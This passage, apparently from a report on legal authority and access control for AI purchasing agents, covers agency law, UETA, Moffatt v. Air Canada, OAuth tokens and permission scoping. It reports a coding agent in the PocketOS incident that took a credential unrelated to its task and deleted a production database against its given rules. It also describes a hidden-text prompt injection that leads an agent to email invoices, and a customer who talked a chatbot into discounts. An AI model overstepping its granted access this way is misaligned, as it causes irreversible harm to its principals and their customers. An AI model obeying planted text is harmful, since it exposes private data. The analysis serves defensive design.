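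Open Casebook notes that apparent authority and estoppel are similar, since in both the agent lacks actual authority and the principal may still be liable for the deal. But estoppel requires the supplier to have spent money or given something up, while apparent authority, as section 2.03 defines it, does not. Some jurisdictions distinguish the two differently. The Ninth Circuit's instruction requires detrimental reliance for apparent agency too, and the South Dakota Legislature's *Ostensible authority defined* includes authority that a principal, "by want of ordinary care", allows a third person to believe the agent has. That definition might cover a firm that carelessly let its agent use the company's order forms, even if the firm had told the supplier nothing.

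Ratification depends on what the firm does afterwards. In its June 2026 summary of section 4.01, the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz wrote that the law may treat a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act as having authorised it. If the manager sees the invoice, knows that the agent overspent, and has staff unpack and use the chairs, the firm has probably ratified the order. It doesn't matter what the supplier believed when it accepted the order. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* applies the same idea under Indian law to a principal who learns that an AI agent bought shares without permission and takes the gain.

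The word "knowingly" could cause trouble for firms that automate more than one step. If another program matches the invoice to the order and pays it, no person at the firm has decided to accept the purchase, so the payment is weak evidence of ratification. It may be better evidence of apparent authority for the next order, because a supplier that has seen the firm pay 5,000 euros for chairs without complaint has some reason to think the agent is authorized to buy desks.

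### Statutes on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) addresses whether a contract can exist when no human has looked at the order. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the states, approved it in 1999. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted UETA, while New York has its own statute. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to start or respond to an action without an individual's review. The purchasing agent fits that definition, although "agent" here does not have its agency-law meaning. The drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

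Section 14, which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces almost word for word, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine. The firm therefore can't escape the chair order merely because no employee saw it. Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat the act of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. The supplier can use a key or code, for example, to prove that the order came from the firm.

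These provisions less clearly hold a principal to an act its instructions forbade. UETA's prefatory note suggests that they do, since it says the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not a human reviewed them. But the same note says that UETA is not a general contracting statute. Section 9 leaves the effect of an attributed record to the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law, and section 14 leaves the contract's terms to other law. The drafters' example is a machine that does what its user set it to do, a computer that a buyer has programmed to order goods when stock information falls within certain parameters. They did foresee programs that might learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

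Proskauer considers a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and whose AI tool buys a pair from Britain for £250. It thinks UETA points towards the user being responsible. But it sees a weakness in the idea that intention comes from "programming and use", because the developer programs the tool, the customer uses it, and the two may want different things. The federal E-SIGN Act, which applies alongside state law, accepts contracts made by electronic agents only if their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so the dispute still depends on general law.

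On the most defensible reading, UETA makes the chair order the firm's order and allows it to form a contract, but leaves open the effect of the secret 500-euro limit. This may leave the firm worse off than if it had employed a person. If a human buyer had placed the order, the supplier would need to establish actual or apparent authority, or some substitute. But if the purchasing agent is a tool, the order is already the firm's own act, and the firm has to find a reason to undo it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) read *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore decision, in a similar way. On their reading, a company had to accept the consequences of its algorithm's conduct even if no human had authorised or foreseen the particular transactions. As they describe it, the dissenting judge was concerned that applying the law increasingly requires pretending that a programmer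 intended what an algorithm later did.

UETA's provisions on errors offer the firm little help when its own agent makes the mistake. Under section 10, an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a web shop, may avoid the result if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and have taken no benefit. The firm cannot rely on this rule because the comments treat an electronic agent's own mistake as a system error and generally leave it to the ordinary law of mistake.

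The firm would do better if it had agreed with the supplier on a security procedure for detecting errors, such as a confirmation call for any order above 500 euros. Section 10 lets the firm avoid the order if the firm followed the procedure, the supplier skipped the call, and the call would have exposed the error. Even then, the supplier could object that there was no relevant error, because the section covers changes and errors in transmission between the parties and the supplier received exactly the order the agent sent. The firm should therefore write the limit into its agreement with the supplier.

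### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim that commentators on AI agents regularly cite, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal heard that Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights in both directions and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused, though one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

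Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from one of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. The quoted words are Rivers's, though later accounts often attribute them to Air Canada. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

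Rivers decided the case on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss. Rivers found all of this proved, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also mentioned terms in its tariff but never produced them, so the decision does not show whether a well-drafted contract would have protected it. Moffatt received C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

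Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation and did not ask whether the chatbot had apparent authority to promise a refund. Negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Apparent authority does not depend on how careful the principal was. The remedies also differ. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, whereas a binding promise entitles them to what the business promised. For Moffatt, the amounts would probably have been similar. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for academic lawyers, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only rather superficially. Although the ruling is good evidence that blaming the chatbot will fail, it is poor evidence about the law of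 agency.

### Chatbots that promise too much

Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should apply apparent authority when a business's chatbot makes a promise it was not authorised to make. The business puts the chatbot on its own site, under its own brand, in the role of customer service. It can monitor and correct the chatbot, but a customer cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. If the business could disown the chatbot's promises, it would save on staff and leave customers to bear the losses from its mistakes. Hinojosa adds that courts need not treat the software as a legal person, because the customer's belief that it has authority comes from what the business did.

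Her opening example shows the difficulty with that argument. According to a February 2026 Reddit post, a customer spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it, up to 80%. The chatbot produced a code, but it did not work in the ordering system. The customer paid a deposit anyway on an order of more than £8,000 and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. If every promise by an official chatbot bound the business, customers would have a strong incentive to talk chatbots into discounts like this one.

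Apparent authority does not go that far, because the customer's belief that the chatbot could offer the price has to be reasonable. Someone who has to press a chatbot for an hour has grounds to suspect that the company never meant to offer the price, and the rejected code was a further warning. The belief must also come from something the company itself did. By installing a customer service chatbot, the company suggested that the chatbot could answer questions about orders. It is much less clear that the company suggested it could negotiate prices, and the fact that the chatbot negotiated does not count as a suggestion by the company. Moffatt, by contrast, asked an ordinary question about the airline's policy and received a plausible answer.

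This approach deals better with gross errors and manipulation than with modest errors. A chatbot that offers a new customer 25% off without prompting may be wrong, but companies make such offers every day, so there is a strong case for holding the business to the promise. The objection that this will discourage companies from using AI is weak, since a company can cap the discount codes its system accepts. Hinojosa would also deny effect to boilerplate disclaimers. That seems right for a sentence buried in the terms of use, but not for a notice beside the offer saying that staff must confirm any discount, because such a notice changes what a reasonable customer would believe.

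### A credential as notice of limits

A credential that the supplier can read might work as that kind of notice. South and colleagues propose that users give their AI agents signed delegation credentials, which identify the agent, the user and the permissions the user has granted. They argue that this reduces the need for apparent authority, because a third party could confirm the agent's authority instead of relying on appearances. Without such information, in their example, a medical portal treats an AI agent using a physician's login as having all the physician's abilities, and opens every patient record to it.

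The proposal rests on an old legal principle. A treatise on contracts, reproduced online as Chest of Books' *Parties To Contracts Insane Persons Corporations Public Companies Part 22*, states that anyone who knows an agent's authority is limited, and contracts beyond the limits, "does so at his peril". If the purchasing agent's token stated a limit of 500 euros and the supplier knew it, the supplier could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the agent was authorized to order 5,000 euros of chairs. The result should be similar if a court treats the agent as a tool, because under the law of mistake the firm has a stronger case if the supplier had reason to know of the error. But this depends on several conditions that may not hold in practice.

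The supplier has to see the limit, so one that only the firm's bank reads gives the supplier no notice. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* describes merchants as relying on a stack of signals, such as a valid session, a recognised platform and an approved payment, none of which proves that the principal authorised the particular purchase. The question is harder when the supplier's software receives the limit but no employee looks at it. Under section 15 of UETA, an electronic record is received even if no individual is aware of it, provided that it arrives in a form the recipient's system can process. Receipt is not the same as knowledge, but a supplier that relies on its software to accept orders is badly placed to argue that a limit the software received with an order does not count.

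The supplier also has to understand the limit. "Maximum 500 euros" leaves unclear whether tax counts or whether the limit is weekly. This doesn't matter for the chairs, because 5,000 euros is too much on any reading. But even if the token clearly stated a weekly total, a supplier could not see from it how much the agent had already spent with the other two. Limits on the purpose of a purchase are harder to interpret. FBT Gibbons asks whether permission to spend $500 on office supplies extends to a bundled subscription or an unfamiliar seller, and a merchant can't answer that any better than the software can.

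The Iowa rule excuses outsiders from searching for secret limits, but a limit attached to the order is not secret, even if a supplier that could have read it says it had no reason to look. The burden of checking, which is the main justification for letting outsiders rely on appearances, is also much lighter when a program can compare two numbers before accepting an order. Yet it is not obviously unreasonable for a small shop whose software cannot read delegation tokens to take a normal card payment. Stern and Greenwood expect courts to consider industry standards, along with representations and disclaimers. The firm's argument would then be weak against the first suppliers to receive such tokens and become stronger as reading them became ordinary practice.

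The firm could agree with its three suppliers that they will check the token, instead of waiting for custom to develop. South and colleagues compare their credentials to the agreed security procedures in UETA. But UETA defines a security procedure as one for verifying whose record it is or for detecting changes or errors. A check on spending authority does neither unless the parties have agreed to treat an order above the limit as an error.

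### When the token and the website disagree

Even if the supplier has seen and understood a limit, that limit is only part of what the firm has communicated. Suppose the token includes a 500-euro limit, while the firm announces on its website that "our AI agent handles all purchasing". The supplier that receives the chair order might have seen either, both or neither.

If the supplier saw only the website, and its system had no practical way to read the token, it has a good claim to apparent authority, because the firm's public statement was broad and chairs are something firms buy. If the supplier saw neither the website nor the token, the website doesn't help it, because its belief can't be traced to a statement it never came across. It would have to rely on something else, such as earlier orders that the firm had paid for.

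A supplier that saw both statements should normally lose. They are compatible, since an agent can handle all of a firm's purchasing and still need approval for anything above 500 euros. The token is also more specific and came with the order. At the least, the difference between the two statements gave the supplier a reason to call the firm. The supplier has a stronger case if the firm had already paid it for orders of 1,200, 2,000 and 3,500 euros, all placed with a 500-euro token. It might then reasonably conclude that the limit applied to automatic payment and that larger orders went on account. A firm that wants its tokens to count as notice has to object when an order exceeds their limit.

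Credentials can also enlarge apparent authority. If a firm limits its agent to 500 euros but an employee mistypes the limit in the token as 5,000, the supplier reads the higher figure in something the firm issued. On ordinary principles the firm should probably have to pay. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential can count as a representation by the principal in this way, including when it misstates the scope the principal granted, and say the question needs more work. The answer could depend on who set the figure. A limit the firm typed in is the firm's statement, one a platform filled in by default is further removed from the firm, and one the agent altered for itself looks like the agent's own act.

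All of this assumes that the agent presents the token. An agent that also has a company card number can omit the token and pay as any customer would, leaving the supplier with no notice of the limit. A careless agent might do this occasionally, and an agent buying the chairs for its own purposes would do it every time, so the firm cannot rely on the agent to disclose its own limits. Either the suppliers must refuse orders without a token, or the firm must make sure that the agent has no other way to pay.

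## How a credential carries limits that a machine can check

The firm wants bad orders to fail even when its purchasing agent tries to place them. The service that checks an order must therefore have the firm's limits when the order arrives. Either the service stores the limits in its own list, or the agent sends them in its token.

### Access lists and capabilities

An access list records who may do what with a resource. For example, a supplier's web shop might have a list that lets the firm's purchasing agent place orders and read invoices, and lets the office manager do both and also change the delivery address. When the agent sends a request, it only has to prove its identity, and the shop then looks up the agent's entry and refuses anything the entry does not allow.

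A capability is a token that names a resource and something its holder may do with it. The firm's bank could issue the agent a signed token good for one payment of up to 60 euros to one supplier. The bank then only has to verify that the token is genuine and covers the payment, without looking up the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the two designs in 1975, calling them list-oriented and ticket-oriented. A doorman with a guest list has to establish each visitor's name, while one who collects tickets only has to recognise a real ticket.

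With a list, the shop's owner can see everyone who may place orders and can block any of them by deleting an entry. But the list needs an entry for every agent, which is awkward if a firm starts a new agent for each task and closes it an hour later. A capability suits short tasks better, since the firm can grant just the permission the task requires. However, anyone who copies a simple capability can use it, and the firm may not know how many copies exist or how to cancel them.

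Most services apply both the limits in a token and their own policies. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The service permits only actions that both the token and its own rules allow.

An agent often has several credentials, though, and it can do whatever any one of them permits. The set *C* of everything that the controls let through is therefore

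*C* = (*T*₁ ∩ *L*₁) ∪ (*T*₂ ∩ *L*₂) ∪ …,

with one term for each credential within the agent's reach. *C* stays inside *M*, the set of actions that the principal allows, only if every term does. A carefully limited token achieves very little if there is an unlimited one in the next folder.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Programs often use permissions without specifying which ones. When a word processor saves a file, it gives the operating system the file's name, and the operating system checks whether the person running the program may write there. Security researchers call permissions used this way ambient authority. An AI agent on an employee's laptop may have a great deal of it, including access to the employee's files, logged-in browser sessions and any keys saved on the disk.

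Norm Hardy described what can go wrong in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that sold computer time offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics, and the company kept its billing file there too. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, which covered it.

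The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the customer, and it could not indicate whose permission it was using for a given write. Under Hardy's remedy, the customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file could not have passed a capability for it.

An AI agent that reads hostile text can become the same kind of deputy. Suppose the firm gives its purchasing agent access to the company mailbox so that it can forward receipts to the accounts department. The agent opens a seller's product page while comparing prices. The seller has added a line to the page, in white text on a white background, telling AI agents that trade customers must email their last three supplier invoices to a given address to get a discount. The software around the model adds the page to the prompt, alongside the firm's instruction.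 The model treats the line as part of its task and calls the mail tool, which attaches the firm's credential. The credential is valid, so the mail server sends the invoices, even though the seller never had access to the mailbox.

Hardy's remedy helps less here. The compiler's weakness was a single input, the file name, and replacing the name with a capability removed that weakness. But any text a model reads can influence its actions, and the agent needs some permission to send mail for its real work. The firm can, however, make that permission narrow enough that misusing it achieves little. If the agent's token covers only messages to the accounts department, the mail server will refuse the seller's address whatever the model has read. Hostile text could still influence choices inside the limit, for example by causing the agent to buy the seller's overpriced paper.

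Kasselman and colleagues add a rule that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials. The surrounding software keeps them and attaches them to requests, so hostile text cannot get the model to reveal a token. This is a sensible rule against theft, but the seller who wanted the invoices never needed to see the token. The draft offers little protection against that kind of misuse, and mentions confused deputy behaviour only as one of several patterns that monitoring should detect.

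### An OAuth grant to an AI agent

OAuth, the standard that lets a printing service fetch someone's photos without their password, works in much the same way for an AI agent. In the firm's case, the office manager is the user, the purchasing agent is the program asking for access, and the bank holds the account. The bank runs an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and a payment service, which accepts them.

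The grant begins when the agent's software sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server, along with the agent's identifier and the access requested. By then, somebody must have worked out that "buy office supplies" requires permission to make payments but not to read old bank statements. Kasselman and colleagues expect this translation to happen in a planning step before the request, and leave the method outside the scope of their draft.

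Next, the manager logs in at the bank, preferably with a phishing-resistant method such as a passkey, and the bank shows a consent page describing the requested access. If the manager approves, the bank sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived authorisation code. How meaningful the approval is depends on how the page describes the access, since a manager who reads only "allow access to your account" has not knowingly chosen any limit.

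The agent's software sends the code directly to the authorisation server and proves its own identity with a separate credential, so a thief who had intercepted only the code could not normally exchange it for a token. The server then issues an access token, which the agent's software presents to the payment service with each payment request.

Finally, the payment service checks the token. Some tokens carry their contents in readable form with a signature, and the service can verify these by itself. Others are meaningless strings, so the service has to look up what they allow on the authorisation server. In both cases, the service compares the request with the token's limits, applies the bank's own rules, such as requiring enough money in the account, and then pays or refuses.

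Many agents also display their own confirmation boxes, where the user can click to approve an action. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the agent must turn that approval into a grant from the authorisation server before it counts as authorisation, for example by having the server send a request to the manager's phone. This matters because faulty or misaligned software can skip a confirmation box that it draws itself. The draft acknowledges that the existing method for phone approvals does not fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task.

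An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, without a user's approval at the time. This is convenient for a program that runs every night, but the token identifies only the agent. A firm that wants its records to show which manager authorised an order should use the kind of token that requires the user's consent.

### The purchasing agent's token, field by field

OAuth's original way of expressing limits is the scope field, a list of short labels such as "payments". Such a label can separate making payments from reading statements, but it has no natural place for an amount or the names of three suppliers. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) adds a field for authorisation details that can hold such limits. Each service defines the kinds of detail it accepts, so the bank could define a "purchase" type with fields for the payee, the currency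 and the maximum amount.

Here is what the purchasing agent's token might contain if the firm's deadline is Friday 11 December 2026 at 17:00 in Paris.

| Field | Value | What the payment service can check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The bank's authorisation server | The signature comes from a server it accepts |
| Subject (`sub`) | The office manager's account | The manager has power over the firm's account |
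| Client (`client_id`) | The purchasing agent | The agent is still on the bank's list of approved programs |
| Audience (`aud`) | The bank's payment service | The token is meant for this service |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 1797004800 | The deadline has not passed |
| Token identifier (`jti`) | A unique string | Nobody has reported this token stolen |
| Scope (`scope`) | `payments` | The request is for a payment |
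| Details: payees | Three suppliers' account numbers | The money is going to one of them |
| Details: maximum | 500 euros in total | Earlier payments plus this one stay within 500 euros |
| Details: goods | Office supplies | Nothing, unless the bank receives an itemised order |
| Confirmation key (`cnf`) | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | The sender has the matching private key |

The expiry is the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in universal time, so it does not depend on the reader's time zone. The software that converted "Friday at 17:00" into that number could have made a mistake. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes for agents' credentials, and in practice the bank would probably issue a series of tokens that each last minutes or hours.

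The audience field stops a token for one service from working at another only if the receiving service checks it, and some don't. In October 2026 an attacker stole a credential from Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. The credential was meant only for finishing software builds, but according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an internal scheduling system also accepted it, letting the attacker read data from other customers' builds.

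The confirmation key protects against the use of stolen tokens. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. A token tied to a key works only for a sender who can also sign the request with the matching private key, so a copy from a log file is useless by itself. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to tie a token to a key. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because they lack this protection and tend to last a long time. Tying a token to a key does not stop the rightful holder from misusing it, because a purchasing agent's signature is valid even when the agent decides to buy something foolish.

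### Limits that need a running count

The payment service can check most of these fields by looking at one request and the clock. The 500-euro total is different because the signed token doesn't change as the agent spends, so nothing in it reveals the earlier payments. The bank has to keep a running total *S* and accept a new payment of *a* euros only if

*S* + *a* ≤ 500.

The arithmetic is simple, but the check is easy to implement incorrectly. If the agent submits two 300-euro payments simultaneously and two of the bank's computers read *S* = 0, both will approve. The bank needs to reserve the money before it approves a payment, so that the second computer's total includes the first reservation. It also has to attach the total to the manager's original grant, not to the individual token. Otherwise an agent that receives a new token every hour could spend another 500 euros each time.

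The running total also has to be kept somewhere that every payment passes through. If the three suppliers each checked the token and kept their own totals, the agent could spend 500 euros with each, or 1,500 altogether. The firm could avoid the need for a shared total by issuing a separate token for each supplier, limited to, say, 200, 200 and 100 euros, but the agent could then no longer spend 300 euros at the one with the best prices.

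The bank cannot use a token or a count to enforce a limit of "office supplies", because it sees the payee and the amount but not the items bought. The supplier's shop sees the items and could refuse anything outside its stationery category, but it would be relying on its own catalogue, which might list a coffee machine under office equipment. A token can contain a limit that no service is able to apply, and the firm should not count such a limit as enforced.

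In a large service, one request may pass through several internal programs. Each program that receives the agent's access token could leak it, and a thief could use it for a different payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token, when the request enters the service, for a transaction token that is valid only for that transaction and its details. If a transaction token for a 40-euro purchase of paper leaked in a crash report, whoever found it could not raise the amount or use it to pay someone else.

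### Showing who delegated what

The bank in this example already knows the manager and can register the agent. A web shop dealing with the agent for the first time has less information. South and colleagues propose signed delegation credentials for this situation. These credentials extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for logging people in, with a set of linked tokens.

The user's identity token comes from an identity provider, such as the service that the firm's employees use to log in. It proves that the provider has authenticated the office manager, and contains nothing about the agent. The agent's identity token identifies the agent and can describe its properties, including what it cannot do. It is only as trustworthy as its issuer. If the company behind the agent signs the token, the shop at least knows who is responsible for a false description, but it has little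 reason to trust a description that the agent's own software filled in.

The delegation token connects the other two. The manager uses it to authorise that particular agent to act within set permissions for a set period. A cryptographic signature lets the shop detect any later change to the token. The token refers to both identities, so another agent should not be able to use it as its own, provided that the shop also makes the agent prove its identity. The shop can then trace an order to the agent that placed it and the person who allowed it.

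In one of South and colleagues' examples, a hospital's agent sends treatment details to an insurer's agent, which checks whether the patient's policy covers them. If neither agent can verify whom the other represents, a fraudster's agent could impersonate the hospital and submit false claims. A secure connection would not prevent this, because it protects the messages but does not prove that the sender has authority to make a claim. South and colleagues also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service could reject an attempt to fill in a personal form with information from work documents.

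These tokens prove that someone delegated authority, which is useful evidence if the firm and the shop later dispute an order. They don't prove that the manager understood the permissions, or that the permissions match what the manager wanted. Because people prefer to give instructions in ordinary language, South and colleagues propose translating these into structured rules that a person can inspect. "Nothing extravagant" might become a maximum price per item, though the manager would still have to notice if the translation was wrong.

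### Where the standards stand

Technical standards for AI agents are mostly adapted from older ones. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, submitted their first draft in March 2026 and a revision in July. The draft treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs its own identity, and combines OAuth with existing methods for identifying such software. The minutes of a June meeting, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), explain that AI is software, so "we are not starting from scratch".

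At an IETF meeting in July, one participant opposed the work at that stage because it conflated definitions, and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. Supporters outnumbered them, and by September the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the draft's record. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still some way from a finished standard. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an engineer at Anthropic, already adapts the framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer.

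The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect AI systems to tools and data. South and colleagues criticised it in early 2025 for lacking broader authentication and identity management. Its later authorisation rules go further. Under the November 2025 version, if a tool server that agents reach over the web uses these rules, it must follow OAuth, reject tokens meant for another service, and not pass the agent's token on to anyone else. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for. But authorisation remains optional, and a tool server running on the user's own computer is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, such as the machine's settings. This leaves a good deal of ambient authority on the machines where programmers run coding agents.

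NIST is at an earlier stage. The draft paper by Booth and colleagues outlines a possible project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to AI agents, and NIST is seeking comments on topics including authorisation, record-keeping and hostile prompts. All three efforts have settled on much the same building blocks for putting limits in a token. The main uncertainties now are whether a firm can work out the right limit for a task and whether the companies it deals with will offer tokens that can express it.

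### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a token without the right limit let an AI agent delete production data at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Much of the public account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an angry post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway, which hosted the company's database, has confirmed some of the main facts and disputed others.

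On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a mismatch between credentials and, by Crane's account, decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live production database.

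Railway's API deleted the volume and its backups without requiring confirmation. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the missing months of records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

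On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Railway's explanation, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, was that it keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted data immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

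When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* pointed out that such systems generate text from patterns and can produce whatever seems likely to appease the user, though many headlines treated the answer as a confession. The answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but better evidence that it had the rules available, since Crane confirmed that they matched Cursor's published instructions and the project's own.

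Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that every one was "effectively root", meaning that it had complete control. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower types existed, and that the token in this case had access to the whole account because Railway's set-up process did not make the choice clear. The documentation largely supports Railway on whether narrower tokens existed, but it also partly supports Crane. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for an account, a workspace (a team's shared area) and a single environment within a project. These types limit where a token works, but the page describes no way of restricting them to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to an administrator's access. Only the OAuth tokens carry permissions that a user has approved one by one.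 Railway (2026) had introduced these in January for outside applications that act for its users, not for a founder setting up a domain from the command line.

A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion if the volume belonged to production. But Crane's token was for managing domains. If those were the live site's domains, even the narrowest ordinary token would have had to work in production, where it might well have allowed the deletion too. Limiting the token to domain operations would have stopped the deletion, and a one-hour lifetime probably would have as well, because the token had been in a file since an earlier job. An audience check would have made no difference, since the agent sent the token to the service that had issued it. Tying the token to a key would have helped only if the agent could not reach the key.

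The deletion depended on the same ambient authority as Hardy's confused deputy, although nobody had tricked the agent. Nobody had given it the domain token for its task either, but it could read the files on the machine, and one of them contained the token, which worked for anyone who found it. The 48-hour delay is useful partly because it works even when the token's scope is wrong. It gives the customer time to reverse a deletion that the token should never have allowed, but it would not help with an act that takes effect at once, such as sending a customer's records to a stranger.

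## Deciding how much access a task needs

A token limited to domain operations would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but someone would have had to choose that limit before knowing what the agent would try. Developers can determine which permissions ordinary software needs from its code, but whoever grants an AI agent access has to predict what it will need.

### Why the right scope is hard to predict

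Agents usually receive their authority before their plans are complete. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may find a resource or change tools only after seeing some results. Firms often respond by granting too much access. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that a company's agent typically gets a fixed set of credentials when someone configures it, covering every tool its role might ever need. The purchasing agent would then hold the company card, the mailbox and the accounting system even when its only job was to buy a box of paper.

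Suppose the firm instead issues a token that only allows orders from the supplier it used last time. The agent cannot see the other two suppliers' prices, so it either overpays or gives up. A token for "payments and mail" would let the agent ask all three for quotes, but would also let it pay a stranger and forward the firm's invoices. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, describes this as a general problem with OAuth, which grants permission to make transfers when the task implies only "transfer $100 to Bob". A token that let the agent read the three suppliers' catalogues and spend up to 500 euros with them would be about right, though the agent would also need some access to email if one supplier quotes its trade prices only that way.

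The permissions also depend on which plan the agent chooses. It could compare prices by reading the catalogues, by emailing for quotes, or by uploading the firm's past orders to an outside service that predicts the best deal. The last plan really does require the order history, so a tool that trimmed each plan to its essentials would still approve that access. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to consider permissions while planning. They write *A*(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires and *G* for those the principal has granted. The agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

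*A*(π) ⊆ *G*,

and should ask for more access only if it finds none.

Some tasks have no single smallest scope. If the catalogues leave out trade discounts, the agent has to use either the mailbox or the order history, and neither set of permissions contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem and notes that one benchmark of agents' tool choices discarded cases where the difference in privilege was ambiguous. Even when a smaller option clearly exists, agents often ignore it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed more than 30% of the time.

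It can also be unclear what an instruction covers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, contrasts the button clicks and forms of ordinary software with the material people give to agents, such as a scanned invoice and a voice message. If the office manager forwards a long email thread with the words "please sort this out", the agent has to decide whether "this" includes the new desk somebody mentioned near the bottom.

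### Rules written by people and by models

The most direct way to set a scope is for a person to write rules. AgentSpec, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, applies such rules whenever a specified event occurs. The firm could write one that runs before each payment and refuses any payee other than its three suppliers. This rule works the same way every time, and a manager can understand it. But AgentSpec relies on the rule's writer to foresee the situation and on the software to observe whatever the rule depends on, so the firm's bank still couldn't enforce the limit to office supplies. A fixed rule can also suit one task but not another. A ban on deleting email makes sense while the agent is answering customers, but it would stop the agent from clearing out junk.

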